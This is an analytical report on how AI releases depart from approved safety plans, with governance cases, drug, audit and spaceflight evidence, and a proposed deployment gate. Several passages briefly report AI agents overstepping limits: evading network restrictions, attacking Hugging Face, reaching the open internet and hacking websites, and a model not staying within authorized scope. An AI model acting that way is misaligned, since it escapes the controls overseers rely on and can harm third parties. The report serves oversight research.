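Testing the right version is especially important when the case for a release rests on safeguards outside the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* discusses GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public in the spring of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute had found it the most capable model in the world on individual cyber tasks. It could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. Anthropic had kept Mythos, a model of similar ability, off the market. OpenAI instead relied on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users and allow them only from vetted ones. The article questions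 whether anyone outside OpenAI knew if these safeguards worked. Even tests on the final weights would not be enough for such a release if the classifiers or access rules changed afterward.

### Someone reports an approval that nobody gave

The people who launch a model often do not attend the meeting where a safety board decides on it, so they hear about the decision from someone else. If that person says the board approved the model, or that the model doesn't need approval, a team with a few days left before launch may believe them without checking. If the claim is false, the person may have lied, misunderstood, or described an approval they expected as already given.

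The most serious claims of this kind about OpenAI concern its joint Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft. According to Microsoft's statement on its AI safety policies for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crosses one needs a review before its first release or before "downstream deployment", such as use in a partner's product. Staff prepare detailed documents for each review, so a genuine review should leave a written record. The documents cover how the companies identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including the results of adversarial tests and, where appropriate, outside evaluations.

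In the winter of 2022, Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors that this board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter summary, takes this account from a book by the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Keach Hagey. Farrow tells a similar story. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, he wrote that Toner had asked for the documentation and found no approval for the most controversial features. The two accounts are consistent but may not be independent, since both may come from Toner or the same documents.

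Toner had already criticized Altman in an interview that Fortune (2024) reported, saying that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter and that Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation" when they raised concerns. The ChatGPT launch is a weaker example of a departure, because it would count as one only if a rule required management to tell the directors first. OpenAI's board chair, Bret Taylor, responded by citing a law firm's review, which had concluded that concerns about product safety were not the reason the old board fired Altman in November 2023. His response does not address whether the safety board had approved the GPT-4 features.

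The second dispute is about GPT-4 Turbo, a later version that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. In a sworn, recorded deposition that the court played in May 2026, she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether he had told the truth, she answered "no", as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. KultureGeek's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati had checked the claim with Jason Kwon, then the company's top lawyer, and found that his account differed from Altman's, according to Exame's *Ex-CTO da OpenAI diz em tribunal que Sam Altman mentiu* (2026).

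Some of the other evidence for this story also comes from Murati. In 2023, Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo that included screenshots about the disagreement between Altman and Kwon. He had got the screenshots from Murati and had not spoken to Kwon. In his October 2025 deposition, he called secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". The screenshots do not add a second witness, but they are still useful because they recorded the disagreement while it was recent.

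Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without any safety review. Schizer, an expert witness on nonprofits, said that a board could not accept such conduct, but he assumed Molo's facts were true and had not examined them himself. Murati's testimony about what Altman told her does not establish that OpenAI then skipped the model's review.

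| Claim | Who made it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The safety board had approved only one of three GPT-4 enhancements | Hagey; Farrow gives a similar account | Journalism based on insiders and internal documents |
| OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter | Toner | Named witness, not under oath |
| Altman wrongly told Murati that lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board | Murati | Sworn testimony about a conversation she took part in |
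| Altman and Kwon gave different accounts | Murati, and screenshots in Sutskever's memo | Sworn testimony, and documents from the same witness |
| Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review | Musk's lawyer | A contention in court |

One reason to take Murati seriously is that she backed Altman's return after the board fired him, so she was not simply his opponent. But she now runs a competing company, which calls for caution. In the same deposition, she accused Altman of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, but she described her criticism as entirely about management. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, which has no bearing on the safety board. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that an advisory jury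 sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims were about OpenAI's nonprofit mission, so the verdict does not settle whether Murati's account is true.

The two stories call for different checks. A director who is told that the board has approved a feature can ask for the record, and a missing record is a warning sign. But a missing record is expected when someone claims that a model doesn't need approval, so Murati had to ask the person who had supposedly made the legal decision. A plan can make this easier by requiring a named person to sign and explain any exemption before the launch.

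OpenAI's approval process now has more formal steps, such as the board committee that can delay a launch and the written Safeguards Report for Astra. These steps make a false report of approval easier to disprove if the people who launch the model check the records themselves rather than rely on someone's summary.

### A partner goes ahead

When a developer shares a model with a partner, the partner often runs it on its own computers and in its own products. The developer may not be able to see which model the partner is serving, or switch it off. The partner also has its own schedule. Its engineers may first give the model to a small share of users and consider this an experiment rather than a release. If everyone expects the safety review to happen before the full launch, nobody may ask for one before the experiment.

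Something like this seems to have happened in India in 2022, when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine before the public knew the model existed. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes the *New Yorker*'s account, which draws on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the joint safety board. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

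This summary doesn't make clear who at OpenAI knew about the test, or when. Madhyamam writes that OpenAI's leadership did not know at the time, but someone at the company advised against the proposal and so must have known about it. Altman's silence at the meeting is serious only if he already knew. These accounts also don't establish that Microsoft was short of time.

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made the story public by telling the *New York Times* that Microsoft had run the test without the board's approval. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied that the test had used GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that it had. Because of that admission, the use of GPT-4 in India is one of the best-supported facts in any of these cases. Accounts of who knew and who objected rely more on interviews. Shaw may have believed his denial. If he did, Microsoft could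 not readily tell which model its own search engine had given to users in 2022, and a company that can't readily tell which model it released can't confirm that it followed a release plan.

Whether the test broke the rules depends on what the rules were in 2022. According to Microsoft's description a year later, a model above the agreed threshold needed a review before any downstream deployment. On a plain reading, that includes a test on even a few real users of a search engine. But Microsoft's statement does not include the thresholds, and the companies may have changed them after 2022.

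The same statement shows how little outsiders could have learned from official documents. Microsoft wrote that the two companies had used the joint process for GPT-4, and that experts had tested Bing Chat with several rounds of attacks before a limited preview. Both claims can be true even if the Indian test came first. But a reader in 2023 would have assumed that the safety board had reviewed GPT-4 before any members of the public used it.

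Microsoft also described its own second review, in which staff evaluate a model's capabilities within a finished product and can add further safeguards and measure their effect. In February 2025, the company published its own safety framework for frontier models. Neither measure would catch a test that engineers do not regard as a deployment. To cover such tests, a release plan has to count the first exposure to any outside user as a release stage and require the partner to report it.

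### The required documents come out late

The people who can write a system card are mostly the people who run the tests, and they have little time to write just before a launch. The product works without the card, so a company can easily launch first and publish the card later. It can also label the first version a "preview" or an "experiment" and promise the card for the official release.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an experimental model, without a model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. Within days, the model was also available to free users. Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. It said that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. In August, about 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of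 breaking safety commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

Nobody needed a leak or a court to discover this case, because anyone could see that the card was missing. Google may, as it said, have finished the tests before the release and been late only in writing the card. It would be much more serious if Google ran some of the tests after the release, because people would then have been using a model that had not passed them. An outsider can tell which happened only if the card gives the date of each test.

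Whether Google kept its promise also depended on the wording. In 2023, Google and other companies had told the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new models, but they had not said how soon. Under that wording, Google met its commitment when it published an adequate report, however late. If the commitment had required publication by the day of release, Google would have broken it on 25 March. OpenAI had taken even longer with GPT-4o, whose system card appeared in August 2024, almost three months after the launch.

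Google's later record is better but uneven. It published a model card and a separate safety report for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the same month it released the model. But it told critics of the updated Deep Think that the existing evaluations still applied. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. A delay like the one in 2025 could now break the law, unless the company can show that the model was neither new nor substantially modified.

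## Whether deadlines cause the departures

Many releases have departed from their plans when time was short, but that doesn't prove that the deadlines caused the departures. xAI's dispute over whether its dishonesty limit covered coding models was about wording, and could have arisen even with plenty of time. A company that cares little about safety might also set an early launch date and tolerate careless checks, in which case moving the date would do very little to improve the checks.

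The argument that deadlines cause departures needs three premises:

1. Deadlines make people check less, or make them readier to accept a reassuring result.
2. The plan required the checking that was lost, so cutting it was a breach and not just an efficiency.
3. The people involved come to regard the breach as normal, so they repeat it and stop reporting it.

If the third premise is false, a single rushed release can still depart from its plan, but a lasting pattern of unreported departures probably can't develop. No study seems to have measured any of this for AI releases, and developers rarely publish the dates on which they finished their tests. The best measurements come from drug regulation, auditing and spaceflight.

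### Drug approvals just before a deadline

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced no time limits for reviewing new drugs. Congress then let the agency collect fees from drug companies to pay for more staff. In return, the FDA had to finish nine out of ten reviews by a deadline, or risk losing tens of millions of dollars.

In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines had more safety problems later. The FDA checked the data and found mistakes. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted the mistakes, said the FDA's own records also contained errors, and stood by his conclusion. In his corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between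 1993 and 2005 had severe safety problems. That is only about 13 drugs, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 24%, and reclassifying a few drugs could change the result considerably.

Carpenter returned to the question with more data in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). He and his colleagues first looked at when the FDA made its decisions, using 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug it had not yet approved. For urgent drugs, which had a six-month deadline, the chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. Reviews from before the deadlines had no such peak. For ordinary drugs, Congress shortened the deadline from twelve months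 to ten in 1997, and the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth. That shift is hard to explain unless the deadline itself changed when reviewers decided.

They then compared what happened to 337 of the newer drugs after approval. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug label, were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. Safety alerts were also more common. Manufacturers discontinued more dosage forms too, but that difference was not statistically significant. The paper describes the first figure as a ratio of probabilities, which slightly overstates the difference in risk. If 5% of other drugs received a warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean about 15% of the pre-deadline drugs did, a little under three times the share.

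An alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longest to review, so they reach the deadline more often, and that they would cause more trouble later however carefully the FDA examined them. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's urgency, the number of existing drugs for the same disease and the company's experience, but none of these fully measures how difficult a particular application was. They also compared the pre-deadline drugs with drugs that had reached a similar point in review before deadlines existed, and the results agreed. This comparison is better evidence against the alternative explanation, because difficult drugs presumably took longest to review then too.

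*Time Enough for Safety*, a comment by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, challenged the 2012 results. Nardinelli had also been the lead author of a reply to the 2008 study. The evidence that deadlines changed the timing of decisions is stronger than the evidence that they made the decisions worse.

Drug companies run their trials before they apply for approval, so a review deadline doesn't shorten the trials. Carpenter and colleagues suggest, based on records of the FDA's advisory committees, that the damage came in the final stage of review, when staff discuss the evidence, write the label and plan how to manage known risks. At an AI company, the equivalent work is interpreting test results, deciding whether a newly found jailbreak should stop the launch, and configuring the safeguards.

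The study supports the premise that deadlines weaken checking, but it can't establish that they lead people to depart from a plan. The FDA's reviewers may have completed every step its procedures required and thought less carefully about each one. Carpenter and colleagues also note that deadlines could do more good than harm, because patients get new drugs sooner.

### When less checking breaks the plan

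Auditing provides more direct evidence of broken plans. An audit team works through a written list of steps, and an auditor signs each one when it is done. Accounting firms also budget hours for the work. Researchers call signing for a step without completing it "premature sign-off."

In a survey for an American commission on auditors' responsibilities, published in 1978, John Grant Rhode found that more than half of the auditors who responded admitted to signing for work they had skipped. They most often blamed tight time budgets. People who confess to skipping work have a reason to blame the schedule, so the survey is better evidence that the practice was common than that time budgets caused it. Linda McDaniel's 1990 experiment, *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance*, is better evidence of causation because she varied the time pressure herself. Auditors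 under more pressure worked faster but less effectively. Both studies are old, and the experiment measured the quality of the work, not how often auditors signed falsely.

Plans can contain redundant steps, and skipping those is no loss. An auditor who thinks a step is redundant can write that down and ask a supervisor to drop it. But if the auditor signs for the step without doing it, the record is false, and everyone who later relies on the file believes the work was done. Similarly, a release departs from its plan if a tester marks a safety test as complete without running it, even if the test would have found nothing.

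AI companies can reasonably object that their tests are getting much faster. An automated attack program can make thousands of attempts overnight, so a team with a week may now test more than a team with a month once did. OpenAI made roughly this argument when it defended its shorter testing periods in 2025. A shorter schedule is therefore not evidence of less testing unless one also knows how much testing took place.

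However, automation speeds up the tests more than the decisions that follow them. Suppose a plan allows ten days for tests and five for people to study the results, and automation cuts the tests to one day. If the company keeps its launch date, people have fourteen days to study the results. If it brings the launch forward by ten days, they have only four, even though the tests are just as thorough. The drug study suggests that a deadline does the most harm at this last stage.

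### How a breach can become normal

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the best-known account of people getting used to danger. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the rubber rings that were supposed to seal the joint. Each time, they analyzed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and continued flying, and the amount of damage they would accept grew. Vaughan, a sociologist, called this the "normalization of deviance".

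Vaughan found that the managers had largely followed NASA's rules, including its formal procedures for accepting risks, even though the seals had departed from their design. People often cite her book as a story about managers who broke the rules to meet a schedule, which is nearly the opposite of what she argued. The schedule mattered because years of pressure to keep flying had shaped what everyone considered reasonable. An examiner who checked only whether NASA had followed its approval process would have found much less wrong than one who asked whether the joint was safe.

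The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 gave the schedule a more direct role. A piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's wing during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return. Foam had come off on earlier flights too, and NASA treated it mainly as a maintenance problem. Managers were working to complete the core of the International Space Station by February 2004, and they had received a screensaver that counted down to that date. After a large piece of foam came off in October 2002, NASA kept flying and postponed the deadline for investigating it until after Columbia's launch. The board treated schedule pressure as one cause among several, alongside tight budgets and a weak safety organization.

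These investigations show how a breach can come to seem normal, but not how often this happens. Investigators study launches that end in disaster, and the same habits get far less attention when a flight lands safely.

The nearest parallel in AI may be OpenAI's testing of checkpoints earlier than the released model, which a former employee criticized in 2025 and which the company now discloses in its system cards. This could be normalization, or OpenAI could have become more open about a reasonable practice. The disclosure doesn't settle which, because NASA's engineers also documented their reasons for accepting damaged seals. It would help to know whether OpenAI now accepts larger differences between the tested and released versions than it did in 2025.

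### Pressure to say that a model is safe

The most candid account from inside an AI company is by Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on its Responsible Scaling Policy. He later led the rewrite that removed the policy's commitment to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the policy's upper danger thresholds, which concerned weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research, within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required protections in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it about as much.

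Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have badly damaged the company, with little visible benefit to the public. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that the protections were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But he writes that under the old policy, the company would "constantly be needing to argue" that its models were below the thresholds or that it had met the requirements.

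Karnofsky's account supports the premise that pressure can bias checking, but the pressure he describes came from what the policy would require if a test went badly, not from a launch date. A company with no deadline would still face it, and giving the testers another month might not help. This kind of pressure may also lead to policy amendments rather than execution drift. Anthropic changed its policy openly, and Karnofsky does not report that staff secretly broke it. Gallagher cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, also about amendments, that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient because investors would not tolerate the cost.

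His account is less reliable as evidence because he was defending a change he had spent about a year pushing for, and making the old policy's incentives look bad helped his case. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the same incentive while explaining Anthropic's own justification, so it adds little independent support.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) is a partial outside check on whether Anthropic's conclusions were biased. It examined Anthropic's report arguing that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and relied partly on later evidence, including its own tests. A company under pressure to find its models safe might well produce a report like Anthropic's, but so might an honest company with immature methods. Anthropic published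 the report alongside its new policy, which no longer required a pause, so the threat of a pause under the old policy can't fully explain the inadequate evidence.

Karnofsky also credits the old policy's demanding commitment with making Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak for help with chemical and biological weapons. The work required many teams to cooperate, and the public commitment gave them a reason to prioritize it. Anthropic activated these protections in May 2025 as a precaution. It had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, but it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Karnofsky concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable. The same may be true of launch dates, since a realistic date can push people to finish safety work that would otherwise drift.

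### The delays of 2026

Several AI companies delayed releases over safety in 2026, so commercial deadlines do not always prevail. Whether these delays count against the argument that deadlines cause departures from approved plans depends partly on why the companies delayed. A delay caused by a failed gate suggests that a company can follow its plan even when that means missing a launch date, while one caused by a public scandal suggests only that embarrassment can lead a company to postpone a release.

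OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August is the best example of a company following its plan. When OpenAI announced that Astra might be at the Critical level, it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the Preparedness Framework required this, and suggests it may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing work on its own model over cyber risks.

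OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face less than a month earlier. Astra was not involved, but in the same week as the announcement, an OpenAI employee told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". The framework may have been enough by itself to cause the slowdown, or the attack may have made the framework's requirements much easier to enforce. Astra launched within a month, so the slowdown was short.

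The pauses in training were more clearly caused by incidents. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September it stopped other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributed the September pause to an agent that had evaded network restrictions on 20 September. The Associated Press instead attributed it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI acted because its existing controls had failed.

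The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is an ambiguous case. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This suggests that a release gate worked, but the decision became public only days after the September pause, when OpenAI was under unusual scrutiny. Without knowing the threshold the model was supposed to meet, outsiders can't tell whether the plan required this decision or whether leaders would have decided differently under less scrutiny.

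The evidence from Meta is weaker. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, cited the delay of its Muse model while implying that the industry did not need to slow down. He had a reason to emphasize the delay, and a delay like this is weak evidence about release gates unless the company identifies the test the model failed.

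These cases show that companies don't always put the launch date first, but a tight date may still make departures more likely. The FDA also missed some of its deadlines, yet its approvals still clustered just before them. The companies' behavior in a year without major public incidents would be a better test.

### How far the evidence carries over

The drug study gives some reason to expect that a fixed deadline will make checks worse, but its numbers should not be applied to AI, because an odds ratio for warnings on drug labels does not estimate how often a rushed AI release will depart from its plan.

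Deadlines should be less of a problem for AI companies than for the FDA in one respect, because a developer can move its own launch date, whereas Congress set the FDA's deadlines. But AI companies probably face more pressure to approve. The FDA can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, while an AI company can meet its launch date only by approving the release. The company also earns money from the product it is judging.

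AI developers can also fix some mistakes much faster than drug companies can. They can tighten a classifier within hours, so it may be sensible to launch with less testing for minor flaws that users will quickly notice. A fast fix doesn't help if someone has already used the model for a serious attack, or if the company has published the weights and can't withdraw them.

The auditing evidence probably applies best to checklists and signatures, because there too people with limited time have to certify that they did work which nobody may ever check. The spaceflight cases apply less directly. NASA flew the same few shuttles for decades, and each safe landing seemed to show that the damage was tolerable. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a safe release is even weaker evidence about the next one, though people might still take the same false comfort from it.

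If developers published the dates when they saved each AI release's final checkpoint, completed its last required test, and launched it, researchers could check directly whether releases with less time between these dates had more safeguard failures or undocumented changes. A clear answer would still take years. Carpenter had 88 drugs near a deadline in his corrected 2008 data and still could not settle the argument, and the leading AI companies make far fewer major releases than that in a year.

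## Checks inside the company

The developer already has the dates, logs and weights that outside researchers would need. At any time, it can compare the release it approved with the one it is running, without revealing any secrets. How well this works depends on who is responsible for the comparison and whether they can stop a launch.

### Who recommends, who decides and who checks

At OpenAI, as in the Astra release, the Safety Advisory Group advises and leadership decides. The group can recommend approving a deployment, or ask for further tests or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership's decisions. When OpenAI introduced its framework in 2023, the board could also reverse executives' decisions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*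 (2023).

The group consists of OpenAI's own leaders, and its leadership rotates on one-year terms. A spokesperson quoted in *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* said the rotation was meant to balance continuity with "fresh and timely perspectives". It may also mean the chair soon works alongside the teams whose launches the group judged. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that in August 2026 OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups. The tests may be just as good under the new arrangement, but it is less clear who would notice if a launch team skipped one.

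Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months describing the dangers of the company's models and the protections in place. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of management that helps choose the directors. The report needs approval from the board and the Trust only if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose.

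The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) also interprets the policy and receives reports of violations. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an early reaction to the 2024 version, complained that the procedure for deployment decisions "isn't much more than CEO and RSO decide". That is still mostly true, although since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi notes that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report, and thinks it should request one next time.

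One clause in Anthropic's policy comes close to promising conformance. Under it, Anthropic will either maintain safeguards as its Risk Reports describe them or record and report any deviation. Anthropic would usually report a deviation in the next Risk Report, so the public may not learn of it for six months, and Anthropic can report only the deviations it notices.

Google DeepMind is the hardest of the three to compare, because its 2026 framework doesn't name who approves a release. The February 2025 version gave examples of the bodies involved, including the company's AGI Safety Council. The council also had to review periodically how Google was carrying out the framework.

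These three are not unusually vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%, and the highest was Anthropic's 75%. Seven developers scored 0% on internal audit, which normally checks whether a company did what it decided to do. The scores cover only published commitments, so a company with a good audit department would also score 0% if it never mentioned the department publicly.

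### One gate, step by step

A company can build part of this checking into the software that deploys its models. Suppose a developer has approved a model for the first stage of a release, to vetted security firms. The approval record might read:

- **Model:** the checkpoint with fingerprint 7c1e
- **Configuration:** system prompt 14, classifier version 6 set to block, logging on
- **Audience:** the 200 accounts on list B
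- **Expiry:** 30 June, 18:00

The gate then works like this:

1. The approver signs the record and stores it where the launch team can read it but not edit it.
2. An engineer asks the deployment system to start serving the model. The system computes the fingerprint of the weights it is about to load and compares it with the record, along with the configuration, the account list and the date. If the engineer has selected classifier version 5, the system refuses and logs the refusal.
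3. The system repeats the comparison every few minutes while the model is running, because someone could change the configuration after launch.
4. At two in the morning, classifier 6 crashes and every request fails. The engineer on duty wants to use version 5 until someone can repair it. A second person, from outside the launch team, has to agree to this override. The system logs both names, the reason and the exact change, and it cancels the override after twelve hours unless the approver amends the record.
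5. The next day, a reviewer from outside the launch team compares the record with what the system served. Every difference should correspond to a logged override.

When the approval expires, the approver has to decide again. A test result from April is weaker evidence about a model in July, because attackers have had three months to find new jailbreaks. People can also use the record to settle arguments about what the approver agreed to. A director with doubts, as Helen Toner had over GPT-4, could look up what was approved.

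Many of the necessary controls already exist, mostly to prevent theft and sabotage. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists security controls that it planned in October 2024, including mandatory code review for production systems, a requirement that more than one person authorize certain access, and software that lets only approved programs run on staff computers. Applying such controls to a model's safeguards is a further step. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described controls that the company was still building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than intended.

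This kind of gate can check only what a computer can read, such as whether someone has signed a required decision, not whether the decision was right. It also relies on the deployment system to report accurately what it is serving, a problem that cryptographic and hardware proofs are meant to solve.

### How the gate fails

If the launch team controls the gate, an engineer whose request is refused can change the record to say "classifier version 5" and try again. The release passes, and the next day the reviewer finds that it matches the record. The company would be better off with no gate, because then nobody would believe that the release matched its plan.

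Routine overrides gradually weaken the check. Suppose the system refuses 40 requests a month, and 38 of those refusals are due to typing errors or outdated account lists. The second person, who must agree to each override, soon learns that a refusal almost always means a clerical mistake and starts agreeing within seconds, even to the two requests that really do depart from the plan. It is better to fix whatever causes the false refusals and to send the approver a monthly count of overrides, so that a rising number prompts questions. Banning overrides would not help, since engineers with a broken service would look for a way around the gate.

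A log written from memory can omit changes even when everyone is honest. An engineer might lower a classifier's sensitivity at 2 a.m. because it is blocking harmless requests, restore it at 6 a.m., and write "restarted the classifier" that afternoon. The log would not show that protection was weaker for four hours. The system should therefore log each change automatically when it happens, and switching off a safeguard must not switch off its log.

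### Anthropic's admissions

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that the company disclosed in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers. A flag meant only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors vetted them, but the screening at many of these vendors could not have stopped even the less skilled attackers whom the classifiers were meant to block.

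Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it used one of its models to search every message the contractors had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people try to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

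That is reassuring but not conclusive. Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got hired by a vendor as a red-teamer, and such a person would have been hardest to spot in the red-teaming transcripts. By subtraction, there were 378 of these transcripts, and staff read a random sample of 30. Finding no misuse in those 30 is compatible with misuse in up to about a tenth of the 378.

Nobody seems to have decided that tens of thousands of contractors should use the models unfiltered, so this looks like execution drift. A gate on Anthropic's public products would not have caught it, because a gate covers only the routes that someone has thought to list. In its February report, Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the chemical and biological risk its models posed in February from very low to low. It also now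 thinks it more likely that there are "other, similar issues unknown to us".

Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms from an outside tip, not from its own checks. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to access models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which ran without its blocking biological classifiers for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

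Similarly, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during cybersecurity tests, according to Zvi, and hacked real websites in three cases. The earliest case dates from April 2026. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, says that Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and objects that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. These incidents happened in tests, not in a release, but they show how long a wrong setting can last when nobody compares it with the intended one.

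Anthropic's earlier admissions were much smaller. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four shortfalls:

- It had completed its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the policy required.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or counting the best of several attempts.
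- The tests in one area had not been designed to establish the required safety margin between current models and dangerous ones.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It began to track the gaps for the third and changed the policy for the other three, most visibly by extending the testing interval from three months to six. It argued that the shorter interval had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. This is plausible, since a deadline in a safety policy can rush people as much as a launch date can. But Anthropic missed the deadline and then decided for itself that the miss didn't matter and that the next deadline should be later. An independent checker might have agreed with these decisions, but people outside the company had no way to know.

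The third shortfall deserved more attention than the first, because a test that fails to draw out a model's real ability can make a dangerous model look safe, while testing three days late changes almost nothing.

Outsiders have also alleged a shortfall missing from Anthropic's list. The policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it released a model significantly more capable than those it had already analyzed. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this duty applied from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, because the company itself regarded the model as publicly deployed from that date. Seven weeks later, Anthropic amended its rules for such discussions and described the change as a refinement.

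### The change to Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions from users of the social network X. xAI said publicly that at about 3:15 that morning someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company admitted that this person had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

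xAI had a review process, but its deployment system accepted a prompt that nobody had reviewed. The company had already had a warning in February 2025, when users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had made that change without asking anyone to confirm it.

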